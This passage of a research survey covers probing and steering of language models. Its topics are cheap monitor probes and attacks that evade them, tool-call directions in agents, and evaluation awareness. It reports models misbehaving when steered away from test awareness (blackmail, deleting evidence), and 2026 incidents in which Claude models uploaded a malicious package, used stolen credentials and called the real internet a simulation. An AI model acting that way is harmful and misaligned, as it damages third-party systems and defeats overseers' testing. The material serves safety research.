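Ordinary probes sometimes transfer well. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model started answering, whether it would be right. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums were up to 85 percent accurate at detecting arithmetic errors in solutions to word problems.

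How well a probe transfers depends on the new inputs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of statement, such as definitions or facts about fiction, usually worked on the others, but they were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The similarity between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well one would do on the other's data when the researchers gave little weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. But this calculation requires a probe already trained on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

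A probe trained on every kind of statement, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. But in a smaller Llama model, steering along a general truth direction made the model worse at favoring correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along most directions specific to one kind of statement made it better. As in the Sokoban network, the best direction for detecting something was apparently not the best one for changing it, though the effects were small and the test contained only factual questions.

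For some monitoring tasks, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the feature that a probe reads. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks only needs to know what the user is asking, and a probe can provide that. The main advantage of a probe is its low cost, since the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes, built at Google DeepMind. The best one was about as accurate as asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for most requests and Gemini for the 8 percent where the probe's classification was least certain gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

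*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends probes as a first filter. Its probes, trained on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user, had an average AUC-ROC above 0.91 on real conversations.

These monitors still depend on correlations that may not hold. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where an attack may take up only a small part of the text. They largely solved this by scoring the most suspicious parts of a prompt instead of averaging over the whole prompt. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who search for harmful prompts that the monitor fails to flag.

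## Language-model agents that call tools and browse the web

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out requests that the model writes, called tool calls. If the model requests a web search, for example, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next request.

Interventions on these agents are harder to interpret than interventions on a board-game network. Suppose an agent's context contains the sentence "The door ahead is locked", and a researcher edits the activations at one word so that they indicate an unlocked door. The sentence is still in the context, so the model can retrieve the true status from it when generating the next word. A decision such as "use key on north door" also takes several words, and the researcher has to guess at which word the decision is made. If the edit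 changes the agent's action, the agent receives different text from then on, so the later steps can't be matched to steps in the original run.

Re-reading may explain an earlier result. Arghal and colleagues could change their grid-world agent's choices only by patching every layer at once.

### Errors in one step and errors over a trajectory

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A surface-level failure is an error in what the model writes at one step. For example, an agent picks a suitable link on a travel site but leaves out a closing bracket, so the command is invalid. A trajectory-level failure develops over several steps, each of which may be well formed. For example, an agent that has to find a footballer's World Cup statistics on espn.com searches Google instead, clicks on a result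 and ends up on Wikipedia.

Patching suits surface-level failures because researchers can often compare two prompts that differ in one detail. A trajectory-level failure, however, may appear long after the step that caused it. If the agent chooses the wrong website at step 2 and gives up at step 7, the activations at step 7 may come from a model that is competently searching the wrong page. Identical activations can also lead to success one day and failure the next if the website has changed.

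Aghzal and colleagues accept that existing methods can partly explain such failures, but argue that a full explanation needs methods that follow a plan across steps. The two kinds of failure are not sharply distinct, though. Aghzal and colleagues count actions on nonexistent page elements as trajectory-level failures because the agent seems to commit to a strategy before considering the page, but anyone with the page's list of elements can spot the error from a single action.

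### A direction that starts a tool call

The easiest decision to isolate is whether to call a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, mainly using the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The model starts each tool call with a special token, so the decision is whether to output that token.

Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of prompts, each with a programming task and a tool for writing files. The prompts in a pair differed only in one verb. For example, one asked the model to "save" or "write" a function, and the other asked it to "explore" or "discuss" the same function. They kept only pairs in which the model called the tool for the first prompt and replied in text to the second. When they copied the layer 24 activations at the last token of the "save" prompt into the "explore" prompt, the model called the tool in all 200 held-out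 pairs.

They then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over the other 300 pairs. This gave a single vector they could add to start a call or subtract to prevent one. The table shows the share of decisions that changed, with random vectors of the same length for comparison.

| Prompts | Calls prevented | Random vector | Calls started | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 18.7% |
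| Web search, databases and email | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Customer-service conversations | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% | 0% |

The random-vector figures for programming come from a separate set of prompts. For web search, databases and email, Gong and colleagues adjusted the vector's length using examples from each task, so only its direction transferred unchanged.

The customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark are the hardest test, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 available tools each. The vector from short programming prompts still worked far better than a random one, but the model made nearly two thirds of the calls even with that vector removed. In a long conversation, other information evidently supports the call too.

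Gong and colleagues repeated the test in six other models, computing a new vector for each. Subtracting the vector prevented 61 to 97 percent of calls, and adding it started 7.5 to 92 percent. For two of these models, the vectors came from customer-service conversations, so their results are weaker evidence of transfer.

### A default that some requests suppress

A difference between two averages does not show which average moved. Suppose a neutral request puts the activations at 0 along some direction. If "write" moves them to 10 and "discuss" leaves them at 0, the difference is 10. It is also 10 if "write" leaves them at 0 and "discuss" moves them to −10. The vector would be the same in both cases, although the first network promotes tool calls and the second suppresses them.

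To find out which description fits Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues used neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process". They also removed parts of the standard text around every request. The table gives the average probability that the model starts a tool call.

| Standard text kept | Neutral request | Request to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| All but the instructions for formatting a call | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
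| All but the description of the tool | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Only the formatting instructions | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With the full text, the model usually calls the tool even for a neutral request, so calling the tool is its default for a programming task. The formatting instructions create this default, and a request to discuss or explore the code suppresses it.

The network's internal features support the same conclusion. Gong and colleagues decomposed its feed-forward steps in layers 20 to 23 with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a step's output from its input. Features that were more active on requests to analyze contributed about twice as much to the difference as features that were more active on requests to write. Zeroing the five features that most strongly suppressed tool calls raised the call rate on requests to analyze from 0 to 25.5 percent. The model still replied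 in text about three quarters of the time, so those five features are only part of the mechanism.

A monitor that checks an agent for a "call a tool" signal could miss calls that happen because nothing suppressed them.

Gong and colleagues measured only whether the model started a tool call. They did not check whether it chose the right tool, filled in valid details or completed the task. In the customer-service conversations, they intervened at one decision and did not follow what came next.

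### Reading the need for a tool, and its risk

An agent can call a tool it doesn't need or fail to call one it does. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to detect from the activations of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, whether a tool was needed. They used recorded agent conversations published by NVIDIA and took the activations just before each step.

They encoded these activations with sparse autoencoders, then trained one linear probe to predict whether the correct next action was a tool call and another to predict whether the call carried low, medium or high risk. The risk labels came from keywords in the tools' names and descriptions. Looking something up counted as low risk, writing a file as medium, and sending an email or changing a password as high.

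They then tested the probes, without retraining them, on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, calculated from their reported counts and error rates.

| Test | Model | SAE probe | Probe on raw activations | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, familiar data | GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% | 51.5% |
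| Need, familiar data | Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% | 50.9% |
| Risk, familiar data | GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Risk, familiar data | Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| Need, BFCL | GPT-OSS | 87.7% | 84.7% | about 88% |
| Need, BFCL | Gemma | 77.7% | 81.9% | about 88% |

On familiar data, probes can clearly decode whether an agent needs a tool. Probes on raw activations decode this more accurately than probes on SAE features, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the SAE probes because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning.

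The off-distribution result is much weaker than it looks. About 88 percent of the BFCL steps needed a tool, so a probe that always answered "needed" would have matched the best probe in the table. The probes may still distinguish somewhat between steps that need a tool and steps that don't, but accuracy alone can't show whether they do.

The risk probe's accuracy also comes mostly from one common answer, "low". It did find 49 of 69 high-risk steps in GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 in Gemma, whereas a probe that always answered "low" would find none. But in one share-trading episode from BFCL, it rated all five steps high-risk, including a simple request for account information. Many of the strongest risk features in Gemma respond to passwords and logins, so the probe may partly be detecting the topic of a conversation rather than the consequences of an action.

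Tatsat and Shater also ran an ablation on the probe's input, not on the model itself. Setting the top 10 features to zero reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 steps, while setting even the top 200 to zero reversed the Gemma probe's prediction in only 1 of 10. Removing heavily weighted inputs from a linear probe has to change its output, so the ablation shows which features the probe relies on but doesn't test whether the model relies on them when it calls a tool. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave interventions on the model's own calls to future work.

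### Web agents that act on missing elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, intervened on the model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model wrote a one-sentence thought and then an action. In 300 episodes, 32.6 percent of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

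The invented actions usually made sense for the task. When the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that the list did not include, although it could have clicked "Shop". Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens and found that, before these errors, later layers tended to settle on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore".

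A linear probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could predict the errors with an AUC-ROC of 0.80. Probes did better just before the model named the page element, even in the first layer. They may have been detecting words the model had just written, such as the type of action.

Aghzal and colleagues then steered the model along the probes' directions. The best edit was in layer 17, just before the model named the element. It turned 85.4 percent of invalid actions into valid ones and made 7.0 percent of valid actions invalid. Doubling its strength made nearly every valid action invalid. They report no comparison with random directions.

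The next test used the same kind of list, but as numbered lines instead of JSON. The steering now corrected only 58.1 percent of invalid actions. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 41 errors in the original test and 31 in the new one, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance would not easily explain it. The steering direction seems to depend partly on how the prompt lays out the actions. Any action on the list counted as valid, so the corrected agent may still have clicked on something useless.

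Edits to individual components were much less effective. The best combination, which amplified every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward steps in three layers, corrected 8.9 percent of the errors. Amplifying a single feed-forward step tenfold often produced gibberish instead of a plausible "Search" box. Extreme values, like zero ablation, can break a network without reproducing its ordinary mistakes.

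The most informative experiment tested where the model gets an element's name. Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions by adding random noise to its activations. For about half of the valid actions, the agent had used the same element name in an earlier step and could recover it from the record of its actions. This is like the duplicate lock signal in the door example, except that the second copy is in the text. A researcher who corrupted only the list would wrongly conclude that these choices did not depend on knowing the element.

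They also tried to make matched pairs for patching by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent invented an action in only 38 percent of cases and otherwise chose another from the list. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28 percent of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. Patching between the runs after that point would mix the effect of the deleted action with the effects of everything else that had changed.

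### Removing a direction while the game continues

When runs diverge, researchers can treat the divergence as the outcome to measure. In a closed-loop intervention, they edit the activations at every decision, let the altered actions change what happens next, and compare whole trajectories.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round, both agents chose A or B. Both earned more if they both chose A than if they both chose B, but each earned more by choosing B whatever the other did. Before choosing, the agents exchanged non-binding one-sentence messages. Across four models and four games, such messages reduced how often agents switched actions between rounds, from 63.8 percent to 18.9 percent.

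For each layer they tested in Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, Lorè and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations after a cooperative message and after a self-interested one. They balanced the examples so that the partner's last action could not explain the difference. They then used the resulting direction in two ways:

- **One choice.** They added the direction to 150 fixed prompts without messages and measured the change in the log odds of A over B, beyond the change from a random direction.
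- **Whole games.** They removed the direction each time an agent chose an action, left the writing of messages alone, and compared 60 games per layer with unedited games that started from the same random seed.

| Layer | Qwen, one choice | Qwen, switching (points) | Falcon, one choice | Falcon, switching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 | 0.030 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 | 0.035 | +58.1 |
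| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 | 0.028 | +52.0 |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 | 0.025 | +13.3 |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 | 0.023 | +30.6 |
| 28 | 0.121 | +7.6 | 0.022 | +1.9 |

Removing the direction from Qwen's layer 22 raised switching from 6.0 to 70.0 percent. The model was still confident in each choice, so the edit did not simply make it act at random.

A direction's effect on a single choice poorly predicts its effect on a whole game. In Qwen, the layer 26 direction affected a single choice more than the layer 20 direction did, but removing the layer 26 direction did not increase switching.

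Feedback can cause this kind of mismatch. Suppose two agents play ten rounds, each always copying the other's last action, and both start with A. They will choose A every time. If an edit makes one agent choose B in round 2, its partner copies the B in round 3 while the first agent returns to A, and they keep swapping actions until the end. That one changed action causes a switch in 17 of the 18 transitions (nine per agent). If both agents instead return to A regardless of what the other does, the same edit causes only 2 switches. The edit changes the round 2 choice in the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the agents respond.

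An edit that always pushes an agent strongly toward A will also leave switching unchanged if the agent already chooses A every round.

Feedback may not be the only reason for the mismatch, because the first test added the direction, the second removed it, and the two used different prompts. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to remove the direction at a single choice, with the history fixed, and compare the result with that of removing it throughout a game.

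The whole-game test also had no random-direction control. Removing the directions found in layers 2 to 18 did not significantly increase switching, so the removal procedure probably doesn't increase it on its own, but removing some other direction from layer 22 might have had a similar effect. The cooperative and self-interested messages also favored different actions, so the direction may represent the recommended action instead of the intention behind it.

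### An answer signal that follows the next mention

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers want to know when in that text the agent settles on an action. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows how a probe can suggest that a model has decided when it has not. The paper does not cover agents that use tools, but the problem applies to any model that names several options before it chooses one.

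In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B worked on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in its conclusion, a probe for that answer was about as accurate as guessing. One token before, the probe was right 85.7 percent of the time, but it could have been detecting either a decision or just the next word.

To separate these, Han and colleagues looked at the token before a wrong candidate first appeared in the model's output, in cases where the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to predict which candidate would appear next and another to predict the model's final answer.

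| Model | Next mention | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probe could clearly decode what the model was about to write from its activations, but could barely decode the final answer, if at all. To check that the probe could have found the answer, Han and colleagues added a signal for the correct answer to Qwen's activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7 percent. The probe would therefore have detected a moderately strong signal of that form, though the model could store its answer in another form.

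The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model's final answer was much easier to decode than the next option it would mention, even before it had mentioned any. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually gave the model's own answer and rarely the correct one. The model, the task, the type of probe and the positions in the text all differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but some of the probes did not train properly.

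Han and colleagues also tried steering Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its final answer. Steering should have worked there if it worked anywhere, but it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

This was the right decision. The edit failed even where the answer had to be present, so the edit itself may have been at fault. For example, the probe might have found a direction the model doesn't use, or the edit might have been too weak. Without that result, the edit's failure at an earlier position could have been mistaken for evidence that the decoded signal was unused. Liu and Chen's preliminary check on their simulator guarded against a similar mistake.

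In a later, exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the full set of layer 20 activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent with no edit. The activations just before a word naturally affect that word. The final answer may have stayed the same because those activations did not store it, or because the model could work it out again from the puzzle still in its context.

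### The environment and the choice of action

These experiments are better evidence about how an agent chooses actions than about how it models its environment. The tool-call vector starts or prevents a call, but nobody tested whether it changes what the model represents about the task. The table of prompt parts suggests that choosing an action can be quite separate from representing the task. Qwen3-8B began a tool call for 95 percent of neutral requests on average, even when the prompt described no tools. The call evidently did not depend on a representation of an available tool, much as the web agent's typing did not depend on a search box being listed.

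Tatsat and Shater's probe has the opposite limitation. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2 percent of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75.5 percent of those missed steps, almost the same share as for all steps that needed a tool (74.0 percent). If it were detecting the model's decision to call a tool, it should have flagged far fewer of the missed steps. It probably detects something about the task, such as whether the user has just asked for new data, and that information does not determine whether the model calls a tool.

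To connect the two, researchers would have to edit a fact about the environment, such as whether a page has a search box, and see whether the agent's action changes to fit it. Deleting an action from the list makes this kind of edit in the text. The agent then chose another listed action in 62 percent of cases, so its choices usually respond to the page. To make the edit in the activations, researchers would take two copies of a page, one with a search box and one without, and patch activations from one copy into the other at the part of the list where they differ. If the agent then typed into the box only when the patched activations indicated one, the feature would influence its decisions. The patch would also have to cover any mention of the box in the agent's record of earlier actions, or the agent could recover the original fact from there.

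## Whether a model's belief that it is being tested changes what it does

A language model's context may describe a company, its emails and a chance to delete incriminating files. It may also contain signs that researchers invented the scenario to see what the model would do. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from deployment, meaning real use. Whether the situation is a test is one more feature of the model's surroundings, and "belief" here means only that the model represents the situation as a test. The model might represent this without using it to decide what to do, just as it might with the color of a door.

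Developers test models largely to predict how the models will behave in deployment. If a model acts differently when it believes it is being tested, its behavior in tests may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

### Test or test format?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, point out that asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test can itself suggest a test. They therefore trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they used in most experiments distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC-ROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts that produced the 0.816 score, so that score is slightly optimistic.

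The probe labeled between 37 and 100 percent of the prompts as tests in each of four sets that researchers use to study deception. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such tests may already look artificial to the model. But they noticed that the prompts labeled as tests were often more structured, and that the probe reacted to real users' math questions when these resembled benchmark questions.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two explanations by having a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or math problems. The table shows the share of prompts that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled as tests. The standard probe was trained only on the kinds of prompts in the first and third rows, as in most earlier work, and the other on all four.

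| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. The second probe may not have learned the real distinction either, although Devbunova concludes that it did and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also describes its signal as genuine. All the user requests came from one dataset and none of the test prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognize that dataset's subject matter. The conversational test prompts were only the opening lines of dialogues, with little to mark them as tests. When Devbunova tried the second probe on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it labeled every one as deployment.

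Devbunova tested a model with only 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be different. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) claims that format matters less as models grow.

### Steering that did no better than guessing

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to change behavior with their probes. Llama answered 58.6 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6 percent when a prompt told it to underperform. They measured how much of the difference steering restored:

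recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 percent, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. The model could therefore respond to this information when it was given as text.

Sparse-autoencoder features did better, recovering up to 25 percent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 percent. Random guessing on these four-option questions would give 25 percent accuracy, which counts as a recovery of 22 percent. A disturbance that merely stopped the model from avoiding the right answers would therefore score almost as well as the best feature. Features related to answering multiple-choice questions were also among the most effective, which fits this explanation.

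A better test uses a model whose behavior outside tests is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during tests as if it were deployed. Type hints are harmless, so a general weakening of the model's safety training would not explain the result. But because the researchers had trained the link between tests and behavior into the model, the experiment shows that steering can reveal such a link but doesn't show that ordinary models have one.

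### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a pre-release study of whether the model's belief that it was being tested changed its behavior. During training, the model's outputs increasingly stated that it was being tested, and SAE features for fake or fictional content became more active on tests of misconduct. Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent being in a test. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against each direction and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence.

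| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, steering against ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of a test by less. This is good evidence that the increase in misaligned actions did not come only from disturbing the model's activations. The control is not a perfect match, though, because the vectors from prompt pairs had different lengths and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strengths to make the effects as visible as possible while keeping the output coherent.

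The steered model still misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of cases on the first test and over 40 percent on the second. The same steering had a much larger effect on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic infers that recognizing tests explains only part of the model's improvement during training.

In longer simulated conversations, steering mostly made the model comply with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient, and that the model is not trying to fool the testers.

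Later results are similar. In a later Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the most effective steering vector raised misaligned behavior above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random controls had much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

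### Recognizing a test without acting differently

On the first test, steering against any of the 14 directions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, but steering against only some of them changed its conduct. One possible reason is that the model would refuse whether or not it believed it was being tested, so removing its representation of being tested would not change what it does. The financial-crimes result fits this explanation.

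Some directions may also control whether the model mentions a test more than whether it recognizes one. Ivanov's thread describes using an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle's answers indicated that Claude very often recognized a blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore leave many runs in which it recognized one.

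Editing a model's written reasoning has a similar limitation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes experiments that edited a model's statements about being evaluated in its reasoning. Covert misbehavior changed in the expected direction, but only partly. The speaker suggests that the model has several motives, or that removing the visible statements leaves the underlying representation in place.

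The kind of test a model believes it is in may matter more than its belief that it is being tested. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compares tests graded automatically with tests judged by a human evaluator. Steering toward the automated grader made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, while steering toward the human evaluator made it less misaligned. In a blackmail scenario, steering toward the automated grader slightly improved alignment, and steering toward the human evaluator had no effect. A probe that detects only the belief "this is a test" could give the same reading in all these cases.

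### When an unrelated direction works as well

Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes a replication by a team at the UK AI Security Institute. The team applied Anthropic's method to GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. As a control, they made a steering vector from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. This vector changed how often the model resorted to blackmail about as much as a vector for being tested did. Steering toward "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering toward "top shelf" led to none, and the model often said the scenario was a test.

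This is a serious problem for the method, because an unrelated direction should have little effect. But it doesn't show that recognizing a test is irrelevant. The book vector also changed how often the model mentioned a test, so it may have affected blackmail partly by changing the model's representation of being tested. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect, but wants more evidence before relying on them.

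A vector's main effect can also differ from what its name suggests. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), researchers steered a model with a vector made from 16 pairs of prompts about tests and deployment. On 528 questions, the model refused clearly less often (p < 0.0001), but the drop in how often it mentioned a test could have been due to chance (p = 0.073). When the researchers edited selected neurons instead, those mentions fell far more at a similar refusal rate. A researcher who measured only refusals after steering might have concluded that the model refused because it recognized a test, when the vector may have weakened refusal directly.

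Anthropic acknowledges the same possibility for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a vector were the average of a direction for "test" and a direction for ethical behavior, steering against that vector would increase misconduct even if the two directions were unconnected in the model. Anthropic considers this less likely because its prompt pairs did not mention good or bad behavior, though the sentences about bookshelves did not mention it either.

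Better controls are difficult to design. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines controls built like the vector being tested, except that researchers randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. With 16 pairs, the signs typically add up to about 4 or −4 instead of 0, so the control keeps about a quarter (4/16) of whatever the pairs have in common. It may then change behavior through the feature it was supposed to exclude.

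### Treating the real internet as a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The four exclude a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

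In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic's first report, in July, largely took such statements at face value. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the evidence was real for only 1 percent of its actions. It described the evidence as part of a simulation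 for 72 percent and didn't address the question for the other 27 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the copies had to answer the question, but the model's failure to address it explains only part of the difference.

The researchers then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there.

| Model | Change to the text | Behavior measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
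| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system is real | Acts outside the sandbox | about 45% | about 45% |
| Research model | Its reasoning states that the target is real | Stops the attack | 5.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Its reasoning states that this is a simulation | Stops the attack | 5.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the company is real | Accesses the company's system | 69% | 67% |
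| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | Accesses the company's system | 69% | 23% |

Given stronger signs that its target was real, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but its actions did not change. It still uploaded the package by its original route unless it was told explicitly that the target was on the public internet. In 22 percent of the runs where it was told this, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

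The internal research model responded much more strongly to a statement that its target was real, although the researchers had to write that statement into its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission, so the belief that mattered was that it had permission. A single measure of whether a model thinks it is being tested would miss these differences.

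Almost all of this evidence is behavioral, but Anthropic also used two tools to read activations. The first measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the description indicated that the environment was real.

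Anthropic calls these results inconclusive and says they only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not match its internal state. The autoencoder can invent details, and it is hard to know how many of the 44 descriptions are errors without knowing how often such descriptions appear in an environment that really was simulated. Even if all 44 are correct, they show only that the information could be decoded from the activations. None of Anthropic's methods changed the activations, so the assessment doesn't establish whether a stronger internal representation of "this is real" would have stopped the model.

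### From tests to deployment

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments, steering against the belief that a scenario was a test made misconduct more common, but in the cybersecurity incidents, the same kind of belief seems to have made misconduct easier to justify. This is probably because a model has a reason to be careful if it thinks a test is designed to catch misconduct, whereas an attack seems to hurt nobody if it thinks everything is simulated. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models and found that the effect also varies between models.

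A simple calculation shows how this affects predictions. Let p be the share of cases in which a model treats its situation as a test, a its rate of harmful actions in those cases, and b its rate in all others. The overall rate is

p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 percent of test cases (p = 0.8) and 10 percent of deployment cases (p = 0.1). If it never causes harm when it suspects a test (a = 0) but does so in 5 percent of other cases (b = 0.05), the rate of harm is 1 percent in testing and 4.5 percent in deployment. If it instead causes harm only when it thinks nothing is real, and does so in 30 percent of those cases (a = 0.3, b = 0), the rate is 24 percent in testing and 3 percent in deployment. Testing overstates the risk in this second case only if the model recognizes real situations. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation, so its p stayed high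 when it should have been low.

Researchers steer against the test feature to try to measure b in the laboratory. If steering also weakens refusals or damages the model's reasoning, the measured value will be wrong. Both a and b also depend on the situation, so a rate measured in a blackmail scenario may be a poor guide to the rate in a cybersecurity task. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

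Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. That was true this time, so the results don't show how often the newer models would mistake real systems for fake ones.

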